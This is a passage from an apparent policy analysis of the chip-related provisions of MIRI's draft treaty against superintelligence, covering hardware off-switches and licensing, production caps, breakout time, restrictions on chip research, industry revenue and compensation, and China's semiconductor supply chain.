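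Most other recent work is on paper or in software. Petrie's off-switch is a circuit design, and Ma and Forzani used a simulator. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classified on-chip metering and off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning that they are plausible but lack working prototypes. It rated joint cryptographic approval of training runs as speculative.

A ban might not need chips that nobody can break into. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident hardware, on which any interference leaves permanent marks, could be enough where inspectors visit occasionally. Such hardware is easier to build than tamper-proof chips, and it would suit declared facilities, which would have inspectors anyway. It would not help with a chip that had disappeared, because nobody could examine it.

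#### From a new design to most of the world's chips

Designers cannot add a circuit to a chip after they have finalised its design. Nvidia introduces a new data-centre architecture every one to two years, so a feature that missed one generation would usually have to wait for the next. Factories would then need time to produce the new chips in large numbers.

A ban could lengthen this delay. Suppose every chip made after a certain date has the feature. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the new chips will make up at least 62% of the stock after one year and 85% after two. But if a ban allows production only to replace worn-out chips, and chips last five years, the new chips will make up 20% after one year and 40% after two. The drafts' restrictions on designing better chips would need an exception for security features.

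Older chips could still do a forbidden run, however quickly the new ones spread. Controlling the older chips would depend more on retrofits and inspections than on anything Nvidia put in its next generation.

### Kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia has opposed any feature that would let someone else disable its chips. Its August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and notes that hospitals and air-traffic systems use Nvidia's GPUs. The post compares these features to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip was designed to give the government access to the keys, but researchers found serious flaws, and the project failed.

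CNAS had already answered part of this objection. The licences it proposes would be public knowledge and would not require secret monitoring or backdoors. Companies already sell hardware on similar terms. Intel, for example, sells processors with features that customers can pay to unlock. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement features only in specialised AI chips, which would leave out much of the equipment Nvidia mentions.

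Nvidia's other argument, that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, is harder to dismiss. An attacker who stole the licensing authority's key could approve any chip, which would defeat the ban but not affect honest users. One who destroyed every copy of the key could permanently disable all the chips that relied on it. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several countries, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. These measures would reduce the danger, but a worldwide licensing system would still be an obvious target in a war.

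Chinese officials worry that American chips may already contain hidden controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that regulators summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over possible "tracking and positioning" features in its H20 chips. Nvidia published its denial in English and Chinese. If a ban required remote deactivation, Nvidia could no longer tell Chinese customers that its chips had no off-switch, and would have to convince them that the switch did only what the agreement allowed.

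This would be difficult to prove. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to detect hidden changes made to a chip during design and manufacture. It finds that none gives enough protection by itself and recommends combining several. Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips to confirm that they match it. Publishing the design would also help, but Aarne and Petrie warn that experts can miss a deliberate weakness in a public design. They mention long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards in this way.

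One proposed solution is to put two security processors beside each AI chip, one made by each side. The chip would work only if both processors produced the same result, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. In the proposal's example, the second processor raises the added cost from 5% of the chip's price to 10%. The two sides would still have to agree on the sealed case around both processors, or use two cases, one inside the other.

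### Who would control the switch

Under the Executive Council's consensus rule, China could veto the remote deactivation of Chinese chips, and the United States could do the same for American ones. If chips instead needed expiring licences and the Council had to approve each renewal, either government could stop every licensed chip in the world by refusing.

Proposals for joint control differ on how many governments would have to sign.

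| Signatures a licence needs | Who could shut chips down | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Either, by refusing to sign | One uses the threat in an unrelated dispute |
| The United States or China | Only both together | A government that cheats keeps licensing its own chips |
| Most of a larger group | Enough members to prevent a majority | Rival alliances deadlock, or one outvotes the other |

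Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. This would protect ordinary users from political abuse, but it would make the switch useless against the United States or China, the two governments most able to build a superintelligence. Requiring signatures from both would let each government stop the other, but in a trade war either might be tempted to shut down its rival's AI services. They could reduce this risk by agreeing to renew licences automatically unless inspectors reported a violation. They could also let small clusters run without a licence, along the lines of the drafts' 16-chip exemption.

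Even a fair switch could make an agreement less stable. If chips enforced the rules automatically and one government secretly found a way around them, it could start training while its rival's chips remained locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because a government that caught its rival cheating could respond at once. This is an argument for using signed reports at declared facilities in the United States and China, and reserving remote deactivation for chips that have left those facilities.

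## Limits on output and on better chips

Even with perfect inspections, governments would have to decide how many new AI chips companies could make and how much better those chips could become. Both MIRI drafts let production continue under monitoring but restrict research on improving chips. The November draft also allows a cap on yearly output.

### Three limits on production

| Limit | September draft | November draft | When it would apply |
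|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at a particular factory | Required | Required | Monitoring is missing or not feasible |
| Cap on yearly output of AI chips | Absent | Optional | The Executive Council agrees to impose one |
| Ban on all new AI chips | Discussed in the notes | Discussed in the notes | A fallback if monitoring and anti-smuggling measures cannot work |

A factory could end a halt by accepting adequate monitoring, but the cap on output in Article VI, paragraph 7 would apply even to factories that inspectors could monitor perfectly. The cap is meant to let owners replace ageing chips, with "modest expansion for approved applications", while preventing a country from stockpiling chips before it leaves the agreement.

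The United States and China would both have to agree to a cap. China might refuse, because a cap could lock in the American lead. If each country could replace only its own worn-out chips, China would stay at about a seventh of American capacity, judging by the import figures from Bogaart and colleagues. Even if China received every new chip, it would need a little over two years to catch up, assuming a fifth of all chips wore out each year. The draft does not specify how to divide the permitted output among countries or companies.

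It also does not specify a unit. A limit on the number of chips would encourage designers to make each chip bigger, and chips can be counted in more than one way. Epoch AI notes that when Nvidia's chief executive claimed sales of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting the two dies in each package separately, so customers had received 3 million packages. A cap in H100-equivalents would avoid both problems.

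#### Why the drafters let production continue

Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and new chips would let more people use it. The benefits could be large, since Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents using today's most capable models.

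The first argument for stopping production is that it would leave no new chips to divert. If factories make 45 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly the current rate, and inspectors lose track of one in a thousand, the missing 45,000 could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours.

A more drastic version would also dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for a superintelligence, which would give other countries much longer to intervene. They reject this option because they believe governments can track chips and verify their use, so the extra time isn't clearly worth switching off all AI chips. Anyone who doubts that inspections would catch a determined government has good reason to disagree.

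### How large a cap would be

A simple model shows how much production a cap might allow. If chips last L years on average, and a fraction 1/L of them wears out each year, then

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − 1/L) + output.

The stock stays the same when output equals the number of chips that wear out:

output = stock ÷ L.

The stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents. Figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* imply sales of about 4.5 million in the last quarter of that year. If quarterly sales kept growing about 2.5-fold a year through 2026, companies would sell about 33 million H100-equivalents that year and be selling about 45 million a year by the end of it. The stock would then be a little over 50 million.

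Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. For a stock of 50 million, the model gives these caps:

| Chip lifespan | Yearly output that keeps the stock steady | Share of the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16.7 million | 37% |
| 4 years | 12.5 million | 28% |
| 5 years | 10 million | 22% |
| 6 years | 8.3 million | 18% |

A cap that held the stock steady would therefore cut production by roughly 60% to 80%, based on an extrapolated current rate. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing, but the change is not statistically significant.

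The model also assumes that the stock contains chips of every age, but most of the world's AI chips are new. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents sold in 2022 and 1.3 million in 2023. If every chip lasted exactly five years, only those chips would retire in 2027 and 2028. A fixed cap of 10 million a year would then let the stock grow from 50 million to about 68 million by the end of 2028.

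Governments could instead allow only as many new chips as owners retired. Factories would then make almost none for two years but have to make about 33 million replacements in 2031, when the chips sold in 2026 wore out. Few companies could keep their staff and equipment through such a gap. A workable cap would probably have to let the total number of chips rise for a while.

The ban could also lead owners to keep their chips longer. Owners often retire a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity, and they would have less reason to do so if better chips stopped appearing. If each chip stayed in use for ten years, maintaining a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would take only 5 million new ones a year.

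#### Where a cap would be easiest to enforce

Governments could limit AI chip production by limiting the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that advanced packaging and HBM, rather than logic dies, were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, and Li and Bye still treat HBM as the limit in their projections to 2027. A quota for each of the three main HBM makers would therefore limit production of most AI chips. It would not cover chips that use other kinds of memory, and a country with its own HBM industry could try to exceed its quota in secret.

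A cap on chip output could be divided the way the US government divided its cap under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The government gave chemical makers tradable allowances based on their past production. Chip allowances based on past sales would favour Nvidia and leave little for new companies, and foreign governments would probably want shares for their own industries.

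### Breakout time

The drafters offer a cap mainly to keep breakout time from shrinking. Breakout time is how long a group would take to build a superintelligence after it started trying, and other governments would have to notice and stop the attempt within that time.

The computing part of breakout time is easy to calculate. The 100,000 H100s that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.8 hours would take about 117 days to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

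Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP below the level they expect to be dangerous, so crossing it would probably not be catastrophic. The larger run better illustrates a serious attempt. Real attempts would also take time to prepare, and some training runs would fail.

Many existing sites have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre had about 300,000 in June 2025, enough for 10²⁷ FLOP in 39 days. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend held, the largest site would have more than a million H100-equivalents by December 2026 and could perform the same computation in less than 12 days.

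#### What a cap could achieve

Suppose a country with a tenth of the world's chips leaves the agreement two years after it begins, and keeps its chips. The table shows how long it would need to complete training runs of two sizes. The times assume the country could make all its chips work together, which would be very difficult if they were in many places.

| Policy during the two years | World stock at the end | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Time to 10²⁹ FLOP |
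|---|---|---|---|
| Production keeps the stock growing 2.6-fold a year | 338 million | 8 hours | 35 days |
| A cap keeps the stock steady | 50 million | 2.3 days | 234 days |
| No new chips, and a fifth wear out each year | 32 million | 3.7 days | 1 year |

A cap would make little difference if a superintelligence needed only 10²⁷ FLOP, because even the 2.3 days it would allow is too short for sanctions or negotiations. At 10²⁹ FLOP, it would give other governments most of a year to respond instead of about a month. The cap would therefore be useful mainly if superintelligence takes far more computation than a single large site can now supply.

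Banning new chips would shrink the existing stock slowly. If a fifth of the remaining chips wore out each year, the world would need about 28 years to get from 50 million H100-equivalents down to 100,000. If every chip failed at five years old, the stock would be gone in five years. The true figure is probably between the two, but either way the drafters' long breakout times depend on destroying existing chips as well as stopping new ones.

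A cap on output would also leave factories' capacity intact. Paragraph 7 is meant to prevent "excess chip production capacity", but a factory running at 22% of capacity could more than quadruple its output if its country left the agreement. The withdrawal rules would require the country to give up the factory's machines, but it might refuse. Controls on equipment sales would therefore limit capacity more than a cap would.

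Scher and colleagues mention other ways to make a breakout harder. Countries could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner's government left the agreement. Gathering chips into fewer sites would also make them easier to watch and disable.

Better algorithms matter at least as much as more chips. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, two years of progress would shorten the training part of a breakout ninefold, while two years of uncapped chip production would shorten it less than sevenfold. A cap on chip production would be of little use unless the restrictions on AI research also worked.

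### Restrictions on chip research

Article VIII extends the research restrictions to hardware. Both drafts restrict "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

Scher and colleagues want AI chips to remain hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s use about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling, which helps intelligence agencies find them. If new chips did the same work with a quarter of the electricity, they would need less than 2 megawatts. New ways of making chips could also weaken controls that depend on there being only a few large factories and one maker of EUV machines.

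Some restricted research would still be legal. A Research Controls division, with a representative from every Party, would sort restricted research into two groups. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and make it available for review. They would have to prevent research in the other group, which the September draft calls "banned" and the November draft calls "prohibited". Neither draft assigns any particular chip project to either group.

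The two drafts also use different tests for restricted research. The September text, in *Article VIII* of *If Anyone Builds It*, counts any work on a faster AI chip. The November draft restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. Nvidia could argue that developing a chip to run old models does neither. But the November draft still lists faster AI chips as restricted work, so an annex would have to specify whether such a chip is covered.

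Under the November draft, the head of the CTB could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk, so a design team could have to stop previously permitted work at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

The drafts also forbid countries to help prohibited research by funding, teaching, publishing, or providing controlled tools. That could affect universities and sellers of chip-design software. The drafters count about 900,000 employees at ten of the main hardware companies, but only a few thousand may be crucial researchers. They suggest that monitoring companies would cost less than monitoring individuals, since a small group of rogue employees could not build a chip factory by themselves.

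#### Nvidia's product cycle

Nvidia's Blackwell chips followed Hopper in late 2024, the improved Blackwell Ultra arrived in mid-2025, and Nvidia has recently begun shipping Rubin. If the monitoring body prohibited faster designs, these upgrades would end. Nvidia could keep making its current chips, fix faults and perhaps add the security features the ban required.

Even a small upgrade could be illegal. The H200 improved on the H100 mainly in its memory, but it would probably have counted as a more performant chip.

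The drafts leave unclear what would happen to chip designs finished before the ban but not yet in production. Article VIII restricts research, so a factory might be allowed to make these chips. Nvidia and its rivals would then have a strong reason to finish as many designs as possible before the agreement took effect. A list of permitted designs, fixed on an earlier date, would remove that incentive.

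A freeze would also stop improvements that mainly help permitted uses. Li estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that operators are getting much more work out of each unit of computing power. Some of these gains could continue through better use of existing hardware, but the freeze would restrict advances in memory and links between chips. The monitoring body could permit improvements that help only with running models, although reinforcement learning makes it hard to separate running models from training them.

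The drafts do not specify whether "more performant" means better than the world's best chip or better than the company's previous one. China in particular would object to the second reading, because it would prevent Huawei from catching up with chips that Nvidia was already allowed to sell. Epoch AI's shipment data imply that the Ascend 910C, one of Huawei's leading chips of 2024, has about three-quarters of an H100's capacity. If the limit were instead the world's best chip, Huawei could keep improving for years, and China's computing capacity could grow even if its number of chips did not.

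#### Foundries and memory makers

TSMC usually introduces a new manufacturing process with phone chips and uses it for AI chips later, so development of nearly any advanced process could be "AI-relevant". The same would apply to ASML's work on more precise EUV machines. Routine work to raise a factory's yield might count as an advance too, since it would produce more working AI chips from the same number of wafers.

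Governments could let TSMC develop new processes but forbid it to make AI chips with them. Phone and PC chips would keep improving, and inspectors already in the factory could check the designs. However, TSMC would have a better process ready for AI chips if Taiwan ever stopped complying. A complete freeze would avoid this risk but would also stop progress in most advanced electronics.

New generations of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be easier to restrict, because AI chips are their main use. Improvements to the underlying memory dies would be harder to restrict, because they also benefit the memory in phones and PCs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron might be allowed to develop better ordinary memory but not to stack it into better HBM.

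#### Phone and PC chips

Inspections might have little effect on other chips, as *If Anyone Builds It* predicts, but a freeze on manufacturing research would probably have a large one. The freeze could also affect processor designers, because both drafts count the NPUs in phones and laptops as AI chips. Taken literally, the drafts would require Apple and Qualcomm to have the monitoring body classify each faster NPU. An exemption for low-power devices would solve most of this problem.

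A production cap could help phone and PC makers at first. Memory companies would have less reason to make HBM and could make more ordinary memory, which would push its price down. TSMC would also have spare capacity for other logic chips, but some of its packaging lines serve mainly AI customers and might stand idle. Over time, phone-chip customers could also have to pay more towards new factories, which AI sales now help to fund.

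### Revenue at risk

Nvidia would lose the most. CIO Dive reports that its data-centre division brought in $51.2 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025, about 90% of the company's $57 billion in revenue. Some of the division's sales were of networking equipment, but most of that equipment links AI chips together, so a cap would reduce those sales too.

TSMC has more customers outside AI. AI chips bring in around a third of its revenue, according to Prickett Morgan's *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (2026).

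The figures for memory makers are older and less certain. SK Hynix reported that HBM made up more than 40% of its DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024. DRAM, the type of memory used to build HBM, was about three-quarters of its total revenue, so HBM was about 30% of the total. Micron had nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue in the quarter ending in August 2025, about 18% of its total. Both companies also sell ordinary memory for AI servers, so their full exposure to AI is higher. Prices have risen sharply since then, and the shares may have changed.

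The table shows the estimated effect of cutting AI output to 22% of its current level, which is the cap for chips that last five years. The estimates assume that prices stay the same.

| Company | Share of revenue from AI | Revenue lost under the cap | Revenue lost under a ban on new AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 90% | 70% | 90% |
| TSMC | About 33% | 26% | 33% |
| SK Hynix | About 30% (HBM only) | 23% | 30% |
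| Micron | About 18% (HBM only) | 14% | 18% |

Scarcity could reduce these losses by raising prices. A company making 22% of its current output would have to charge about four and a half times as much for each chip to keep its AI revenue unchanged. That seems unlikely, because the ban would also end the demand for chips to train larger models. SK Hynix and Micron could recover some of their losses by making ordinary memory instead.

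ASML does not report how much of its revenue depends on AI. Its losses could be proportionally larger than TSMC's, because chipmakers buy most new machines to expand. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 machines that each last 20 years. It needs five new machines a year to replace old ones, and 25 if it also wants to grow by 20% a year. When growth stops, its orders fall by 80%, even though it makes as many chips as before. A cap that cut AI output would leave it with surplus machines, and it might order none for AI chips for several years.

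### Compensation

The drafts do not promise chip companies any compensation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The Takings Clause, the Fifth Amendment's rule on compensation, would give more help to people whose chips the US government seized than to companies that could no longer sell new ones.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it required them to hand over part of their crop. By the same reasoning, an agency that confiscated a company's H100s would probably have to pay for them. Compensation would be less certain if the agency required the company to move the chips to a monitored site but let it keep the right to use them.

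Courts have often allowed governments to limit production without compensating owners. During the Second World War, the US government ordered gold mines to close to free their workers and equipment for more urgent uses. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the owners were not owed compensation because the government had not taken possession of the mines. It had reached a similar conclusion in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) about a brewery that lost most of its value when Kansas banned alcohol.

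Courts usually weigh three factors when a rule restricts property without seizing it: the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. Nvidia could point to the size of its losses. The government could reply that it was preventing a grave danger to the public and that existing export controls had given investors reason to expect regulation. Nvidia's claim for lost future sales would probably be weak, but a ban would be so unusual that any prediction is uncertain.

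The clause would also do little for foreign companies. TSMC might have a claim over its Arizona plant, but not over American rules that reduced orders at its factories in Taiwan. SK Hynix and ASML would depend mainly on South Korean and Dutch law.

#### Who might pay

Under the November draft, the Executive Council's members would fund the coalition's regular budget, so the United States and China would initially cover all of it. The draft does not extend that budget to companies' losses. Governments could buy working chips from their owners, and an appendix suggests they could also buy broken ones at a lower price.

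Buying the remaining small clusters would be affordable. Recent Nvidia chips cost very roughly $15,000 per H100-equivalent, so 1% of a stock of 50 million would cost about $7.5 billion. Buying the entire stock would cost about $750 billion, but neither draft requires this.

Governments might choose to compensate chipmakers even if no court required it. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would give up a large source of income to comply with rules that two other countries controlled, and payments could persuade them to join. The Montreal Protocol has a fund through which richer countries help poorer ones meet its requirements. A chip fund would have to work differently, because most of the companies that lost money would be in rich countries.

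Chip buyers could cover part of the cost through higher prices. If governments capped chip production and auctioned permits, makers would spend some of their extra profit from scarcity on the permits. With a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents a year and an assumed price of $2,000 per permit, the auction would raise $20 billion a year, about half of what Nvidia alone could lose in a single quarter, judging by its 2025 revenue. Shareholders would probably bear most of the remaining loss.

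Some money could go to researchers instead of companies. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so they would not sell their skills to other countries. Chip designers who lost their jobs could pose a similar risk by joining a secret project. Funding them to work on tamper-proof hardware would reduce that risk and help build the security features a ban would need.

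## How far concentrated production makes the duties enforceable

Most of the duties in the MIRI drafts depend on only a few places being able to make AI chips. If fifty countries had such factories, inspectors at TSMC would see only a fraction of new chips. According to the drafts, production is concentrated enough for inspectors to see nearly all new chips.

### The chokepoint argument

The drafters' notes on Article VI make an argument with four steps:

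1. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and an advanced logic die, which factories print with EUV machines.
2. One company makes the EUV machines, one makes about 90% of the most advanced dies, and two or three make most of the HBM.
3. A country would find it hard to copy these factories in secret.
4. Inspectors at the existing factories would therefore catch nearly all new AI chips.

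In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, one co-author speculated that about three factories make all the logic dies, so inspectors could visit them and track whatever left. An earlier MIRI paper put the number of cutting-edge factories at fewer than 20. Memory, packaging and testing plants might bring the total to a few dozen.

The September notes on the If Anyone Builds It website present this argument without mentioning China. Two months later, Scher and colleagues added that they did not want to overstate it, because China's emerging supply chain already produces "some notable AI chips". They still considered monitoring quite feasible.

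The argument applies only to new chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a rival proposal for a US–China deal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% of a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents would be 600,000, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under three weeks. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

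### China's second supply chain

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, their total computing power would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

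For a ban, a chipmaker's absolute output matters more than its share of total production. A year of Huawei's chip output, gathered in one place, could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 13 days.

#### Chips without EUV or HBM

China has no working EUV production, so SMIC, its leading foundry, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes each layer several times to print finer details. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that Chinese companies stockpiled from ASML before export restrictions took effect. Refusing to sell China EUV machines therefore limits how good its chips are but doesn't stop it from making them.

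Half of Huawei's 2026 chips probably don't need HBM either. Epoch AI expects 750,000 of them to be the Ascend 950PR, which appears to use slower memory related to the kind in phones. Another 430,000 would use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years, 240,000 Chinese HBM, and 80,000 newly smuggled HBM.

The 950PR is a serious problem for the first step of the drafters' argument. It has about half an H100's arithmetic speed, and a factory can make it without either of the two inputs the drafters would watch most closely. Inspectors who identified AI chips by their HBM would miss 750,000 chips in one year. Its slower memory makes the 950PR less useful for some work, but a ban would still have to cover the chip.

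#### The memory shortage

SMIC could make far more AI logic dies than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively forecast that SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

A rough calculation shows how much room that leaves. Each Ascend 950 contains two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and a wafer has space for about 143 dies. If only 40% of the dies work, one wafer yields about 28 chips. The 1.07 million chips of the 950 series would then need about 37,000 wafers, which SMIC's advanced lines could process in less than three weeks at the 2026 rate. Designers of phone chips and other AI chips compete for the same lines, including Cambricon, which planned to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips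 in 2026*.

HBM supply limits Huawei's AI chip production. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028.

### China inside or outside the agreement

If China joined, inspectors would also inspect the factories of SMIC, CXMT and Huawei. These would be harder to check than TSMC's, because inspectors would have no foreign supplier's records to compare with the factories' own.

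They would also contain many unfinished chips. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At the 2026 rate, around 700,000 950-series chips would be in production when inspectors arrived, and nobody outside the companies would have counted them when their production began.

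Enforcing a ban would also require counting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that has not yet been built into AI chips. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the supply to last until some time in 2026. A government that saw a ban coming could stockpile memory in the same way. Article V would register AI chips but not separate HBM stacks, so an annex should require a declaration of those as well.

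If China stayed out, members could refuse to sell it machines, memory and chips. Present American policy is close to this, and Huawei has nearly doubled its output under it. China is also choosing to rely less on foreign chips. In late 2025 it told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic ones, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. Without China, a ban would not cover a country that can already make hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents a year. Scher and colleagues treat Chinese participation as essential.

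### New designers and factories

Nvidia's customers are becoming its competitors. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's share of the world's HBM use falls from 52% in 2026 to 44% in 2027, as Google, Amazon and others design more of their own chips. The monitoring body would therefore have to review designs and track sales at more companies. Monitoring factories would be little harder, because Google and Amazon rely on TSMC and the same few memory makers as Nvidia.

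New factories matter more. TSMC began volume production in Arizona in late 2024, and Nvidia celebrated the first Blackwell wafer made there in October 2025. Samsung agreed in 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla in Texas. Intel makes its most advanced chips in Arizona, and Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with heavy government backing, aims to start mass production in Hokkaido in 2027. South Korea's memory makers are also expanding.

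The "three addresses" are therefore out of date or soon will be, but this adds fairly little difficulty. All of these logic factories use ASML's EUV machines, so their locations are known, and all are in countries that would probably join a ban if the United States did. Suppose the number of logic factories doubled from 20 to 40, with 30 resident inspectors at each. At an assumed $200,000 per inspector, the 1,200 inspectors would cost $240 million a year, as much as Nvidia's data-centre division took in every half-day in late 2025.

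A wider spread of factories would also help a ban in one way, since a dispute over Taiwan would no longer affect nearly all production. But it would give the United States a complete domestic supply chain, which it now lacks, with Nvidia's designs, TSMC's and Intel's factories, and Micron's memory. Cutting off supplies to a country that broke the agreement is a much weaker threat if that country can make everything itself, and this would be as true of the United States as of China.

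#### Older processes

A factory does not need the latest process to make a usable AI chip. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 with a 7-nanometre process in 2020 and the V100 with a 12-nanometre one in 2017, and neither needed EUV. By the drafts' measure, about three A100s or eight V100s equal one H100.

A group that wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents could make about 790,000 V100s instead. At a 70% yield, these would take roughly 18,000 wafers, less than a month's work for a medium-sized factory. GlobalFoundries in New York and UMC in Taiwan have processes of about this generation, so a strict reading of "potentially producing" AI chips would add them to the inspectors' list.

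Chips built to old designs would be easier to find once running, because the 790,000 V100s would draw about 240 megawatts, more than three times as much as the H100s they replaced. They would also need millions of HBM stacks. Ordinary consumer chips would be an even worse substitute, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out.

### How long a newcomer would take

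AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) gives the best public estimates for lithography. It takes China's starting date and adds the time that ASML and its partners needed.

Commercial work on EUV began with an industry consortium in 1997, and TSMC first used the machines for 5-nanometre chips in 2020, 23 years later. At the same pace, China would reach that point in 2038 if counting from 2015, when Beijing made EUV a national goal, or in 2044 if counting from 2021, when serious development probably began. A comparison of China's 2025 prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 gives 2037 to 2039.

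| Step | Who controls it in 2026 | When a rival might compete |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML alone | Late 2030s for China, by ASML's pace |
| DUV machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips | ASML almost alone | Mid-2030s for China, by ASML's pace |
| Leading logic dies | Mainly TSMC | Samsung and Intel already can; SMIC not before 2030 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT has started, about two generations behind |
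| Advanced packaging | TSMC leads | China already has strong packaging firms |
| Chip design | Nvidia leads | Many companies already do |

EUV is the only step in the table with a single supplier and no close rival. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, so a rival has to build a comparable supply network as well as the machine itself.

These dates are a baseline rather than a prediction, because China can learn from what ASML tried and has former ASML engineers to help. A state investment fund has $48 billion for its current phase, and lithography is one of its targets. AI could also speed up software, simulation and experiments, though the AI Futures Project considers the size of the speedup very uncertain. However, Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive chemicals used with two older types of DUV machine, and they have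 barely begun to develop those for EUV.

#### Tests of the forecast

A month after the forecast, The Information reported in *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type below EUV. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented this as embarrassing for the forecasters.

The two are compatible, because the forecast was for large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometre chips on Chinese machines, which is much harder than building a few machines. China planned only five for 2026 and about 20 for 2027, according to The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage*. By comparison, ASML makes about 130 immersion DUV machines a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Still, mass production began a year before the earliest date then reported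 for China's most advanced DUV maker, which is a reason to move the forecast somewhat earlier. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that the toolmaker SMEE also said in November 2026 that its chipmaking machines were entering volume production, with more than 90% of their key components from China.

Progress on EUV has been slower. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that the prototype's performance fell far short of commercial needs and that experts doubted China could build a viable machine within a decade.

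#### Slow, but how visible?

The drafters expect outsiders to notice an attempt to copy the supply chain. China's EUV prototype is a reason not to rely on that. Former ASML engineers built it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines, and the public learned of it only when Reuters investigated in December 2025, as Semafor recounts. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier. Even in July 2026, The Information's sources would not name the company mass-producing DUV machines. The government aims to have the EUV prototype making working chips in 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

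A laboratory with one prototype is much easier to hide than a factory that makes thousands of wafers a month. Analysts already track Huawei's new factories by name. The evidence therefore supports the drafters' view that a frontier chip factory would be hard to hide, but there is much less assurance that anyone would detect the years of toolmaking before it.

### The governments that would have to agree

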